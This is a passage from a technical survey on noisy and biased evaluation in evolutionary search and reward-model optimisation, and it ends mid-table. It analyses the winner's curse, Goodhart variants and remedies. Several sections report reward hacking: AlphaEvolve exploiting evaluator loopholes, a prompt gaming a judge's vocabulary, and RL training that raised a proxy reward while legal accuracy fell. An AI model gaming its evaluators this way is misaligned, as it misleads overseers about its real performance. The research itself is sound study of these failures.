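Antipov and Doerr also tested noise that can flip several bits at once, with strings of up to 512 bits. When the evaluator flipped one bit on average, the program that kept old scores found the best string within 100n² iterations in all but one of its runs. At 512 bits, the re-evaluating program reached less than a tenth of the maximum value on average. With rarer noise, one flipped bit in every 512 evaluations, it still never finished within that limit and reached 59% of the maximum. At that noise level, the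 program that kept old scores took about as long as it would without noise.

### When no candidate deserves the lucky score

On LeadingOnes, a false score of 50 is always the true score of another string, usually one bit away, and the program can correct the error by finding that string. For noise that flips several bits, Antipov and Doerr's proof requires the noise to be weaker than the mutations, so that a mutation is more likely to repair an error than new noise is to make it worse. They expect the result to carry over to other problems where this holds, but they have proved it only for LeadingOnes.

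The search can take much longer when the string whose true value matches the recorded score is further away. In their one slow run, on 256 bits, the noise had hidden three zeros at once. The chance of a repair in any iteration was then of the order of 1/n³, or one in 17 million, and the run took more than nine million iterations. The same problem occurs on the quadratic function. With a step size of 0.5 and e = 1, the parent's average overvaluation is nearly nine times the standard deviation of a mutation's effect, and the search almost stops.

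In some problems, no candidate is truly as good as the stored score. Ant colony optimisation searches for short paths through a network by sending out simulated ants, which move at random but are more likely to take connections with more "pheromone". The program adds pheromone along the best path found so far, so later ants tend to follow it. Horoba, Sudholt and colleagues (2010), in *Ant Colony Optimization for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, studied such a program with noisy length measurements and constructed a network in which, with independent noise, the ants cannot find even a reasonable approximation to the shortest path in exponential time. The survey *Theory of Estimation-of-Distribution Algorithms* (2018) attributes the failure to the fact that the program never re-evaluates its best path.

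For example, one route to work might always take 10 minutes, while another averages 12 but takes 8 on one day in ten. A program that stores its best time will eventually record 8 minutes for the erratic route. The steady route can never beat that, so the program keeps the route that is slower on average, even though neither route reliably takes 8 minutes. If the program times the stored route again before each comparison, the erratic route wins only one time in ten.

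*Ants easily solve stochastic shortest path problems* (Doerr, Hota and Kötzing, 2012) proved that a slightly different ant program efficiently finds the paths with the shortest expected length, under mild conditions. *Analysis of Evolutionary Algorithms in Dynamic and Stochastic Environments* explains that this program differs by re-evaluating its best path whenever a new one competes with it. Gradual learning probably also helps, because one wrong comparison changes the pheromone only a little, whereas a program with a single parent loses that parent as soon as it accepts a worse offspring.

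The original ant program fails only with certain kinds of noise. Horoba and colleagues found that it works efficiently if the noise is perfectly correlated, and according to the survey it also succeeds if the noise has the same distribution on every connection. In the two-route example, the problem arises because one route varies more than the other. Stored scores therefore add to the bias towards erratic candidates, because an erratic candidate needs only one exceptional result to keep its place.

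Studies of these ant programs and of LeadingOnes make up most of the theory on keeping old scores. Antipov and Doerr know of only one other such running-time analysis, *Runtime Analyses of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms in the Presence of Noise* (2023). It also found that search can tolerate noise well without re-evaluation, but attributed this to the variety that a search with several objectives maintains, so the result may not apply to searches with a single objective.

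### When improvements are very rare

In *Runtime Analysis of the (μ+1)-ES in a Homogenous Progress Model*, Lengler and Ravi (2026) analyse a newer model for searches in which almost every change does harm. The model is based on a suggestion by Esteban Real, who drew on his experience of tuning machine-learning systems. Each mutation changes true performance by a normally distributed amount with a negative mean and a standard deviation of 1. Every candidate gets one noisy score when it is created and keeps it, and the program discards the candidate with the lowest score at each step.

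In their noisy simulations the mean change is −5, so only about one mutation in 3.5 million is an improvement. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 2 and a single parent has an accurate score. About one offspring in 80 matches or beats that score. An offspring that just matches it has scored 5 units above the average offspring, but only a fifth of the variance in offspring scores comes from true differences, so on average 1 of those 5 units is real and 4 are luck. When this offspring becomes the new parent, it is on average 4 units worse than the old one, even though their scores are equal.

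Only about one attempt in 35,000 produces an offspring that matches the same score again, and that offspring is on average another 3.2 units worse. The solutions get worse and then the search stalls, but the stored score never falls. In Lengler and Ravi's simulations, noise of this size reduced the long-run rate of progress in small populations by several orders of magnitude.

Re-evaluating a single parent would be even worse. The program would accept about 5% of all offspring, nearly all harmful, and lose about 0.2 units per step indefinitely. In the simulations, larger populations recovered much of the lost speed, and the best population size increased with the noise. Lengler and Ravi have proofs only for the noise-free case, where a single parent is best. They leave open whether the best population size in the noisy case would persist in longer runs.

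### Adding to the old score instead of replacing it

The re-evaluating programs in these comparisons discard the parent's old score and use one new measurement. A program can instead average the new measurement with the old ones, so a parent's score becomes more accurate the longer the parent survives. Averaging gradually removes a lucky parent's advantage and reduces the effect of a single unlucky measurement on a good parent.

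Prestwich, Rossi and colleagues (2008), in *A steady-state genetic algorithm with resampling for noisy inventory control*, built a genetic algorithm to plan orders for a warehouse with random demand. Each candidate is a plan for 100 periods, and one measurement is the total cost in a simulated run. The program measures every new plan 25 times, then uses it to replace the worst plan in a population of 30. It then takes 25 more measurements of whichever plan currently looks best, unless that plan already has 1,000. A plan that looks best only because of luck is therefore measured again, and the new measurements will show that it is worse than it seemed.

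The plan that the program chose had been measured about 1,000 times, while discarded plans had been measured only 39 times on average. The program found cheaper plans than a version that measured every candidate 1,000 times. One rival method's plans had even lower reported costs, but none survived long enough to collect many measurements, so part of that method's lead may be luck. Prestwich and colleagues had to set the figure of 25 by hand. They present detailed results for only one set of demands and costs, though they report the same ranking of methods for the others they tried.

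## Errors that measuring again does not remove

Repeated measurement helped the warehouse program because every simulated run drew new random demand, so the errors in a plan's cost tended to cancel out. Many other errors don't cancel. A fixed set of questions, a learned judge or a simulator with a bug may give a candidate the same wrong score every time, and the average of those scores is then wrong by the same amount.

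A practical way to sort errors is by what would correct them:

| Error | What corrects it | Clear case | Borderline case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh noise | Measuring again | Drag in a wind tunnel, which fluctuates with the air | A randomised simulation that always starts from the same seed |
| Frozen sample error | New test items | An instruction scored on the same 64 questions in every generation | A constraint checked only at a fixed grid of points |
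| Systematic error | A different or better evaluator | A statistical model that replaces an expensive simulation | A reward model trained on too few human comparisons |
| Exploitable flaw | Repairing the evaluator | A simulator whose arithmetic breaks down for large forces | A judge that gives credit for certain words |

A simulation computes its random numbers from a starting value called a seed. If every run uses the same seed, repeating the simulation reproduces the error exactly, because each run draws the same random numbers. Changing the seed between runs makes the error vary.

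Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve sometimes found loopholes in their evaluators instead of genuine solutions. Some loopholes arose because the evaluator tested a condition that should hold everywhere, such as a function being positive, only at separate points. A function can pass such a test and still be negative between those points. Testing new points would expose it, but the search can adapt to any fixed grid of points, so a lasting repair has to cover the gaps between them.

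A reward model learns from a finite number of human comparisons between pairs of answers, and part of its error comes from which comparisons it saw. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found that training a reward model four times over on the same comparisons did not improve the answers it selected, while training it once on four times as many comparisons improved them substantially. This sampling error is fixed once training ends, so it is systematic for a search that uses the finished model, because new prompts and repeated scoring do not change what the model learned.

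*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a production system in which a rewritten prompt raised the share of explanations that passed a judge's check from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary. Precision in identifying defects, the actual task, did not change. A judge's preference for certain words is a systematic error, and a search can exploit it once it can supply those words without the quality that usually accompanies them.

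### Finding out which error is present

A designer can separate the errors by changing one part of the measurement at a time. Suppose a search has selected an instruction with a score of 82%, using a language model as the judge and a fixed set of questions:

| Measurement of the selected instruction | Result |
|---|---|
| Score at selection | 82% |
| Average of many new runs, same questions and judge | 80% |
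| Average of many runs on new questions, same judge | 75% |
| Human experts grade those new answers | 67% |

Fresh noise accounts for 2 points of the overstatement and frozen sample error for 5. The remaining 8 points come from the judge. Having the experts also grade some ordinary instructions would show whether the judge's error affects the search. If the judge overrates those by 8 points too, the error is constant, and Wahi points out that adding a constant to every score leaves the ranking unchanged. If the judge overrates ordinary instructions by only 1 point, selection has favoured something the judge gets wrong.

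Reading the answers may reveal a specific flaw in the judge, such as giving credit for a stock phrase. If the designer fixes the flaw and the judge's score drops from 75% to 69% while the experts' grade stays at 67%, the flaw accounted for 6 of the 8 points by which the judge's score had exceeded the experts' grade.

These differences are also estimates. On 500 new questions, a result of 75% has a standard deviation of about 2 points, so a test of that size cannot establish small effects. The experts also make mistakes, so the last row measures the distance from the best available standard, which may differ from the truth.

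### Exploited simulators

Evolutionary search found exploitable flaws long before language models did. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts from researchers in the field. One concerns Karl Sims, who in the 1990s evolved simulated creatures made of connected blocks and scored them by their average speed over the ground. He hoped they would walk, but they became tall and rigid and fell over, which gave them a high speed for a short time. The simulated physics was sound, but the score rewarded falling as much as walking. Sims had to let each creature settle before he started measuring.

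In another account, Robert Feldt tried to evolve a controller for the cable that stops aircraft landing on a carrier. Solutions with nearly perfect scores appeared almost at once. They applied forces that would have torn a real aircraft apart, but the values were too large for the computer to store and rolled over to zero, so the simulator recorded no strain on the aircraft.

Lehman and colleagues classify the tall creature that falls over as a case of a misspecified fitness function, and the force that overflows as an exposed bug. Measuring either solution again gives the same high score. New test items may not help either, since a tall creature also falls over on different ground, and a large enough force overflows for any aircraft. The editors chose the collection's 32 accounts from 90 submissions, so it shows what can happen but not how often.

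### How the errors fit the variants of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant classify failures by how the link between measure and goal breaks, not by how to fix them, so their four variants only roughly match these four errors.

The regressional variant of Goodhart's law covers any random error, including both noise that changes with each measurement and error from a fixed sample. A designer still needs to tell these two apart because they need different remedies. Averaging repeated measurements reduces the noise, but it doesn't reduce the error from a sample that stays the same.

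Surrogates and reward models mostly belong to the extremal variant, in which optimisation pushes candidates into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant divide this variant into model insufficiency and change of regime. In model insufficiency, the relationship fitted to ordinary cases is too simple, such as a straight line fitted to a curve that looks straight over a short range. In a change of regime, the relationship itself is different at the extremes, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. Feldt's overflow is another example. Reward models fit the extremal variant only loosely because they also misjudge ordinary answers, and that part of their error is closer to regressional.

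In the causal variant, someone intervenes on the measure, or on something linked to it, without affecting the goal as expected. For example, a teacher can raise grades by altering them, without teaching the students anything. Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length, which may correlate with quality because informative answers tend to be long. Padding an answer makes it longer but no more informative. Choosing among existing answers is only selection, but an evolutionary program also intervenes, because it makes new candidates by changing old ones.

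Adversarial failures require another agent with its own goals. Sims's creatures had no goals, so their behaviour wasn't adversarial, although it looked like cheating. The classification is less clear when a language model writes the candidates and can work out how the evaluator scores them. Gao and colleagues thought the models in their 2022 experiments were too weak for adversarial strategies, but warned that more capable models might not follow the patterns found in those experiments.

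### Evaluators that stand in for something expensive

Designers often accept a systematic error to save time. Jin and Branke give the example of aerodynamic design, where a single three-dimensional flow simulation could take over ten hours on a high-performance computer. A program can instead fit a statistical model, called a surrogate or meta-model, to a modest number of simulated designs and use the model's predictions as scores. Jin and Branke distinguish the resulting error from noise because, once the surrogate is built, its error for any given design is fixed, and evaluating the design again with the surrogate cannot reduce it. Correcting the error requires running the true simulation on some of the designs, so designers have to balance many fast, inaccurate evaluations against a few slow, accurate ones.

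A surrogate model's error can be described as systematic, meaning that its average is not zero. For selection, the average error matters less than how the error varies between designs. For example, if a surrogate overrates only thin wings, the search will fill the population with thin wings.

A reward model is a surrogate for human judgement, and it is now the most closely studied example of optimising against a learned score.

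### Choosing the best of n answers

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n answers to a prompt and the system returns the one with the highest score. This resembles one round of evolutionary selection with n candidates. If the reward model's errors behave like independent normal noise across the answers, the normal model applies unchanged. Under this assumption, Gao and colleagues derive the same shrinkage formula for the winner's true reward.

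However, the designer cannot measure reliability in the usual way, by scoring the same answers twice and correlating the scores. The reward model always gives the same text the same score, so the correlation is 1 no matter how bad the model is. Using that value in the breeder's equation would imply that the winner's entire measured advantage is real. To estimate how much of it is real, the designer needs scores from a trusted evaluator.

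Selection with a reward model stops resembling the breeder's equation when it continues for more than one generation. In the equation, offspring inherit quality but not luck. A reward model's error, however, depends on features of the text, such as length or a confident tone, and a rewritten answer keeps many of them. It therefore inherits part of the error, and later generations can add to it.

Best-of-n sampling cannot accumulate errors in this way, because it only picks among answers that the language model writes. The chance that it returns a particular answer is at most n times the chance that the model writes it. Suppose exploiting a flaw takes six independent features, each present in a tenth of answers. One answer in a million has all six, so the best of 1,000 will contain the full exploit at most 0.1% of the time. But if each feature raises the score on its own, a program that tries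 one change at a time and keeps those that raise the score needs about ten attempts per feature, or 60 in total.

### The first measurements of over-optimisation

Over-optimisation means that the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality levels off or falls. Measuring it with human judges would take very many comparisons, so Gao and colleagues instead treated the scores of a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as true quality. They trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's choices between pairs of answers. They then used the proxies to select answers and scored the selected answers with the gold model.

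For best-of-n sampling, the true gain followed the formula

gain = d × (α − β × d), with d² = log n − (n − 1)/n

Here d² is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the returned answers have moved from the language model's usual output. The constants α and β set the initial rate of improvement and the strength of the decline, respectively. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data with n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β.

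The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. Because d grows very slowly with n, the gain falls gradually as n increases past the peak. If the peak were at n = 1,000, choosing the best of 60,000 answers would still give 91% of the peak gain, and the gain would not reach zero until n was about 50 billion.

Normal errors cannot produce this decline. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to extremal errors, as selection moves towards answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. They also trained the language model directly against the proxy by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The true reward again rose and then fell. Reinforcement learning moved the output much further from its starting point than selection did for the same gain, so equal divergence does not mean equal over-optimisation.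 All these results are limited by the use of a gold model to define the truth, which leaves out any gap between what human judges choose and what they really want.

Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the same pattern in small artificial worlds, such as a grid that an agent crosses to reach a goal. They built each proxy by mixing the true reward with a random one, then optimised it with increasing strength. In 19.3% of 30,400 cases, the true reward eventually fell from its peak. The researchers computed the rewards instead of sampling them, so noise did not cause these falls. The percentage depends on how they chose the worlds and proxies, and is weak evidence of the rate in practical systems.

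In their geometric explanation, the available behaviours form a solid with flat sides, and the proxy and true rewards each increase steadily in some direction through it. If the two directions are less than a right angle apart, following the proxy also raises the true reward until the path meets a side. The path must then turn to run along the side, which may lower the true reward.

In a simplified case, an answer has accuracy x and length y, each between 0 and 1. The true reward is 2x − y, because padding wastes the reader's time, but the proxy is 2x + y. Starting from x = y = 0.2, optimisation raises accuracy twice as fast as length until accuracy reaches its maximum, at x = 1 and y = 0.6. By then the true reward has risen from 0.2 to 1.4. After that, only more length can increase the proxy, so optimisation pads the answer until y = 1, and the true reward drops to 1.0.

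### Measurements from 2026

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model experiment on a larger scale to measure how the best achievable gain depends on the amount of preference data. The gold model had 70 billion parameters and the proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and tried values of n up to 8,192. The peak true gain grew roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons multiplies M by 500 but raises √(log M) by only 40%.

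Aouad and colleagues explain this with an idealised model in which the true rewards of different answers are independent normal draws. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the data contain no information about any other answer, so its expected reward is average. No method can do better than return the best of the compared answers, and the expected best of N normal draws grows no faster than √(2 log N). They conclude that optimising against a reward model is much like choosing among normal draws using noisy comparisons, which also fairly describes one round of noisy selection. With the smallest proxy, a curve proportional to log M fitted almost as well as one proportional to √(log M), and the square root fitted clearly better only with the larger proxies.

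Some of the comparisons in their study were deliberately noisy. A simulated annotator sometimes preferred the worse answer, which made 33.6% of the labels wrong. These labels stayed fixed throughout training, so the annotator's random errors became permanent errors in the proxy.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, measured how often best-of-n selection does harm with existing reward models. They used answers whose correctness a program can check, so they needed no gold model. Their analysis starts from the fact that best-of-n sampling depends on only one curve, the average true quality of answers at each rank of the score. The top of this curve matters more as n grows. With 4 answers, the selected answer is in the highest-scoring 1% of all possible answers about 4% of the time, and with 64 answers about 47% of the time. A reward model that is wrong only about the answers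 it ranks in the top 1% will therefore look fine in a small test, and no test with 32 answers per prompt can show that 1,000 would be safe.

They combined 13 reward models with five tasks, giving 65 pairs, with 32 answers to each prompt. In 59 pairs, answers in the top eighth of the scores were no worse than average. The six exceptions all came from the same programming task:

- With one reward model, the share of correct programs peaked at n = 2 and was 5.9 percentage points lower at n = 32.
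- With three others, every increase in n did harm, and choosing a program at random would have been better. By n = 32 the losses were 7.6, 16.5 and 17.1 points.
- For the remaining two the evidence of harm was weaker.

Gui and colleagues did not establish why programming was the exception. Ordinary ranking accuracy worked about as well as their special measure of the top scores for identifying the dangerous pairs, so these reward models were poor in general and not only among the top scores.

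Average accuracy is a less dependable guide when optimisation changes the language model itself. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes reward models that write out their reasoning before giving a score. They consistently do better on validation tests than models that give only a score, but the advantage shrinks, and often reverses, once a language model trains against them.

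Training can also do much more damage than the selection experiments suggest. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a language model trained in legal reasoning by reinforcement learning against a proxy. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, the proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while accuracy on 84 held-out cases fell from 50% to 33%. On a held-out set of 320 cases, the trained model got 141 wrong that it had answered correctly before training and only 4 right that it had previously missed. Its answers had become longer, with more citations and legal jargon. The tasks and proxies differ too much between these studies to attribute the contrast to the optimisation method alone, but it would be expected if training accumulates errors and selection among fixed answers does not.

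### Whether held-out data settle the matter

The legal study could detect the decline because it had correct answers for its held-out cases. Scoring those cases with the proxy would have made the decline look like progress. The usual advice to test the winner on held-out data is therefore incomplete, because it does not specify who or what should do the scoring.

*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) examines a field where researchers routinely use a model to predict outcomes they did not observe. For example, past records used to assign refugees to cities show whether each refugee found work in one city, but not what would have happened elsewhere. Researchers train a model to predict the missing outcomes, choose the assignment with the best predictions, and often estimate its benefit from predictions too. Of 55 papers in *Management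 Science* that reported gains from such optimised decisions, 53 evaluated them with a model, and 35 of those used the same model that had chosen the decisions.

To measure the resulting error, the three researchers simulated a placement system with 43 locations. A refugee's chance of finding work depended on the person and on the location, but no location suited some people more than others. Because each location also had a fixed number of places, no assignment could raise the expected employment rate. The program trained on 33,000 simulated refugees and then assigned 1,000 new ones. Model-based evaluation still showed stable gains of around 60%, similar to the 22–75% in published studies of real refugees.

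The 1,000 refugees were new, but their predicted outcomes came from the same model used to assign them. A natural remedy is sample splitting, which uses half the data to train a model for choosing assignments and the other half to train a model for evaluating them. This works if the models' errors are pure noise, because the second model's errors are then unrelated to the choice. Bastani and colleagues prove with two constructed examples that sample splitting can fail when the models share a bias.

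In one example, as a treatment increases, the outcome rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 at 99% of the maximum treatment, then drops to 0 at the maximum. A straight line fitted to the data has a typical error of only 0.06. Using this line, the program chooses the maximum treatment, for which the line predicts an outcome of 0.995, but the true outcome is 0. If a model is fitted to each half of the data, the second has the same error as the first, because with enough data both halves give the same line.

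In the other example, the model has the correct form. Refugees with a favourable trait x earn b × x more than average in either of two cities, but nearly all past refugees went to city B. The data therefore hardly distinguish an effect of the trait in both cities from an effect only in B. Regularisation, a standard technique that keeps a model's coefficients small, assigns half of the effect to B alone. The model then predicts that people with a negative x would lose less in city A, and that sending them there would produce an average gain of about 0.2 × b. The real gain is zero, and a second model trained on separate data has the same error.

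The 60% figure comes from a simulation in which the researchers retrained the evaluating model on resampled versions of the original training data, not on split samples. The resampled data are not fully independent of the original. For one type of model the false gain remained, for another it shrank but was still large, and for a third it nearly disappeared. The case against sample splitting rests on the constructed examples, which prove that it can fail but not that it usually does.

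Testing an evolved instruction on new questions removes the luck in the original questions, but if the same judge grades the answers, its errors remain. Likewise, testing on new refugees with predicted outcomes keeps the errors in the predictions. Held-out data remove both the luck and the errors only if the outcomes are real or come from an evaluator that doesn't share the judge's mistakes.

Real outcomes can be too few to be useful. Inverse probability weighting, the standard unbiased method, counts only the refugees who had already been sent to the recommended city by chance, and weights them more heavily to represent the rest. With 43 equally large locations, that would be about 23 people out of 1,000. An employment rate of 34% measured on 23 people has a standard deviation of about 10 points, so even a real improvement of a quarter would be hard to distinguish from none. Bastani and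 colleagues therefore conclude that model-based estimates cannot establish the benefit of the published refugee assignments, not that the assignments are ineffective. After seeing the criticism, the team behind one of the assignments produced new estimates of its gains that do not rely on predicted outcomes.

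## What reduces the error, and what each remedy costs

Most remedies for error use up some real outcomes, such as those of refugees who happened to go to the recommended city, and these are often scarce. A designer can use measurements to find a better candidate or to report the winner's performance more accurately, and the best plan for one aim is often poor for the other. The remedies here reduce fresh noise and frozen sample error, but not flaws in the evaluator.

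### Sixteen evaluations

Take the earlier example, where true performances have a spread of s = 3 points and each measurement has independent noise of e = 4 points, and let the budget be 16 measurements. The normal model gives these averages, in points:

| Plan | Winner's real advantage | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|
| 16 candidates, measured once | 3.2 | 5.7 |
| 8 candidates, measured twice | 3.1 | 2.8 |
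| 4 candidates, measured four times | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| 2 candidates, measured eight times | 1.5 | 0.3 |

The first plan finds the best candidate but reports the least accurate score, and the last plan does the opposite. Measuring eight candidates twice is a good compromise here, since it halves the overstatement and gives up less than 0.1 points of real advantage. With three times as much noise (e = 12), it would also find a better candidate than measuring sixteen once, with a real advantage of 1.4 points instead of 1.3.

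The designer can also divide the budget between choosing a candidate and estimating its score. Measuring eight candidates once each, and then the winner eight more times, gives a real advantage of 2.6 points, the same as measuring four candidates four times each. The average of the eight new measurements has no selection bias and a standard deviation of 1.4 points.

### Repeated measurements or a larger population

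Fitzpatrick and Grefenstette (1988), in *Genetic Algorithms in Noisy Environments*, studied the trade-off between the effort spent on each candidate and the number of candidates in a generation. Their analysis showed that less accurate evaluations sometimes make the search more efficient. They found further evidence in a program that aligned digital images.

A larger population can offset noise even if the program measures each candidate only once. Promising regions of the search space usually contain many similar candidates, so one candidate's unlucky score matters less when a close relative has a lucky one. Jin and Branke call this implicit averaging, as opposed to the explicit averaging of repeated measurements. They collected conflicting findings on which works better when the number of measurements per generation is fixed:

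- For one genetic algorithm, a larger population was better than more measurements per candidate.
- For an evolution strategy on a simple quadratic function, Beyer's theory favoured more measurements over more offspring. Experiments agreed, both on that function and on one with many local optima. Adding parents was also worse than measuring more.
- When the strategy averages several parents to make each new candidate, adding parents was better than measuring more, provided that the ratio of parents to offspring was suitable.

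The second and third findings concern the same quadratic function, so the difference must come from how the program uses its parents. A likely reason is that averaging many parents cancels much of the random, harmful part of their mutations, while the parts that lead towards the goal add up. A program that copies single parents doesn't get this benefit.

Rattray and Shapiro, in *Noisy Fitness Evaluation in Genetic Algorithms and the Dynamics of Learning*, worked out how many extra candidates make up for a given amount of noise. They analysed Boltzmann selection, in which a candidate's chance of reproducing is proportional to exp(β × score), and a larger β means stronger selection. A normal error multiplies this chance by a random factor whose average is the same for every candidate. In an infinite population these factors cancel out and the noise has no effect. In a finite one, a few lucky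 candidates take too many of the places. For weak selection, a noisy search matches a noise-free search with N₀ candidates if its population is

N = N₀ × exp(β²e²)

The program needs 28% more candidates if βe is 0.5, 2.7 times as many if βe is 1, and about 55 times as many if βe is 2.

The formula also shows how to combine repeated measurement with a larger population. Measuring each candidate m times divides e² by m, so the total number of measurements is proportional to m × exp(β²e²/m), which is smallest when m = β²e². If βe is at most 1, one measurement per candidate is enough, and any further measurements are better used to enlarge the population. If βe is 2, the total is smallest with four measurements per candidate and 2.7 times as many candidates as the noise-free search. This takes 11 times as many measurements as the noise-free search, compared with 55 times as many if each candidate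 is measured once. These larger figures are rough, because the formula assumes weak selection. Rattray and Shapiro used their result to find the best number of training examples for scoring a simple neural network, with new examples drawn for each evaluation.

### When averaging fails

With unbiased noise, averaging enough measurements always makes a search behave as if there were no noise. In *Analysis of Noisy Evolutionary Optimization When Sampling Fails*, Qian, Bian and colleagues (2018) constructed problems where the errors do not average to zero and this remedy fails. Most of these problems use strings of n bits whose true value is the number of ones. All the search programs re-evaluate their parents in every generation.

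In the first problem, the evaluator returns the true value half the time and 2n minus the true value otherwise. With n = 100 bits, a string with 90 ones scores 90 or 110, and a string with 80 ones scores 80 or 120. Every string's scores average 100, so averaging removes the only information in them. Qian and colleagues proved that a program with one parent and one offspring needs exponential time, however many measurements it averages.

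A program with 3 log₂ n parents (about 20 for 100 bits) that discards only the lowest-scoring one solves the same problem efficiently. The best string can get the lowest score only if all the others receive falsely high scores at the same time. With 20 parents, the probability of that is at most 1 in 2¹⁹, or about one in 500,000. As discussed earlier, a program that drops only the worst candidates tends to keep those with a high lower quantile. The lower quantiles of these scores equal the true value, while their mean is useless.

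In the second problem, the evaluator returns the true value or its negative with equal probability. Every string's scores average zero, so averaging repeated measurements fails again. This time the high scores are the true ones, and a program with one parent succeeds by picking the highest-scoring of 8 log₂ n offspring. For both problems, a population whose size does not grow with n is too small.

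Normal noise can instead favour averaging over larger populations, so neither remedy is better in general. Qian and colleagues cite proofs that when this noise has a large variance, a program with one parent can solve the ones-counting problem efficiently by repeating measurements, but a program that relies on a growing population of parents cannot.

Repeated measurement can stop working if the program does too much of it. In LeadingOnes, a string's true value is the number of ones before its first zero. Suppose the evaluator flips one random bit before each measurement. The search then takes exponential time with one measurement per candidate, polynomial time with about n⁴ log n, and exponential time again with n⁵ or more. The string of all ones averages (n − 1)/2, because every flip lowers its score. A string whose only zero is in last place averages 1/n higher, because the flip sometimes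 turns that zero into a one. With 100 bits, the averages are 49.50 and 49.51, so a program with very precise averages selects the wrong string and keeps it. This is a systematic error as defined earlier, and further measurements only make the program choose wrongly more often. The practical risk is small, since even the useful number of measurements is over a hundred million per candidate for 100 bits.

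### Spending more on close calls

A fixed number of measurements per candidate is wasteful, because some comparisons are much easier than others. If two candidates differ by 10 points and each measurement has noise of 4 points, two measurements of each are enough to make the typical difference exceed two standard errors. If they differ by 1 point, it takes about 130 measurements of each. Adaptive sampling adjusts the effort during the comparison:

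1. Measure both candidates a few times.
2. Compare the difference between their averages with its standard error.
3. If the difference is clearly larger, pick the higher one.
4. Otherwise measure both again, up to a fixed limit, and then pick the higher one.

The limit matters because the hardest comparisons are also the least important. Choosing the worse of two candidates that differ by 1 point loses only 1 point.

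According to Jin and Branke, Aizawa and Wah were probably the first to propose varying the number of measurements. One proposal was to take more measurements in later generations, and the other was to take more measurements of candidates whose scores vary more. Later methods concentrate measurements on candidates that have a good chance of being selected.

Qian and colleagues gave what they describe as the first theoretical support for adaptive sampling. They constructed a problem that takes exponential time with any fixed number of measurements, or with a parent or offspring population enlarged up to any fixed power of n. As the search approaches the goal, it passes through a region where the average score ranks strings correctly, so many measurements help. In the next region the average ranks them wrongly, but a single score is usually right. Their adaptive rule measures two strings once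 each and accepts the result if the scores differ by between 3n and n⁴. Otherwise it measures each string n⁵ times. This solves the problem in polynomial time, but only because the two limits match the regions of the problem. The proof shows that adaptive sampling can succeed where the other remedies fail, but it gives little guidance on setting the limits when the noise is unknown.

Adaptive sampling can raise the false alarm rate because the program tests the data repeatedly as it accumulates. A test with a 5% false alarm rate when used once has a rate of about 19% if the program applies it ten times at equal intervals and stops as soon as the difference seems significant. The extra false alarms do little harm when the program is choosing between two equally good new candidates, but they matter when it is deciding whether to replace a working incumbent.

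### Accepting only clear gains

Another way to protect the incumbent is to replace it only if the offspring scores higher by at least a set margin. Jin and Branke report that the best margin is known for an evolution strategy on the noisy quadratic function, and that the rule is closely related to a hypothesis test.

In the earlier example with poor rewrites, the average rewrite was truly 4 points worse than the incumbent, with a spread of 3 points and noise of 4 points in the measured gain. A loop that tests one rewrite at a time and accepts every positive gain loses 0.33 points per attempt on average. If it instead requires a margin of 7.1 points, Hu and Tang's threshold, it gains 0.008 points per attempt but accepts only 1.3% of rewrites. If it averages four measurements of the gain, the best threshold falls to 1.8 points and the expected progress rises to 0.058 points per attempt. That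 is seven times the progress for four times as many measurements, so in this case a margin works best together with repeated measurement.

On some problems, requiring a small margin of improvement is enough by itself. One example is maximising the number of ones in an n-bit string when the evaluator sometimes flips one random bit before counting. Without a remedy, a program with one parent solves this efficiently only if the flip happens in at most about (log n)/n of evaluations. Qian and colleagues cite proofs that it remains efficient even if every evaluation is noisy, provided that it accepts a new string only when the measured count rises by at least one, or that it measures each string three times.

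Setting the best margin requires knowing how good the average rewrite is and how much rewrites vary. ZayxShawn (2026), in *PACE*, proposes a test that needs neither number. It works like a series of bets on whether the candidate is better than the incumbent:

1. Start with a stake of 1.
2. Give the candidate and the incumbent the same question, and ignore the result if both are right or both are wrong.
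3. Multiply the stake by 1.5 if only the candidate is right, and by 0.5 if only the incumbent is right.
4. Accept the candidate as soon as the stake reaches 20.
5. Reject it if the questions run out first.

If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, each bet is at best fair, so the stake cannot grow on average. A stake that starts at 1 then has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The program can therefore check after every question and stop early without raising the error rate above 5%. A designer who wants a 1% limit can require a stake of 100.

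However, the test misses small improvements. A candidate needs at least eight wins and no losses, or ten wins and one loss. If the two instructions disagree on 20% of questions, a set of 40 contains only about eight disagreements, and the candidate would have to win every one. More questions do not fully solve the problem, because with these multipliers the stake tends to shrink unless the candidate wins more than 63% of the disagreements. A candidate that wins 60% is a real improvement, but the test has less than a 50% chance of accepting it, however many questions are available. Smaller bets would detect it more reliably but take longer.

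ZayxShawn tested the method on language models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, while a second model proposed edits to their instructions. The loops selected on 40 questions, and 120 other questions served to check the accepted edits. In one experiment, the starting instruction contained a harmful sentence that an edit could remove. The task was school mathematics, with five runs for each of two model sizes:

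| Model and rule | Edits accepted per run | Share with no gain on the check | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion, any higher score | 3.4 | 42% | 57 points |
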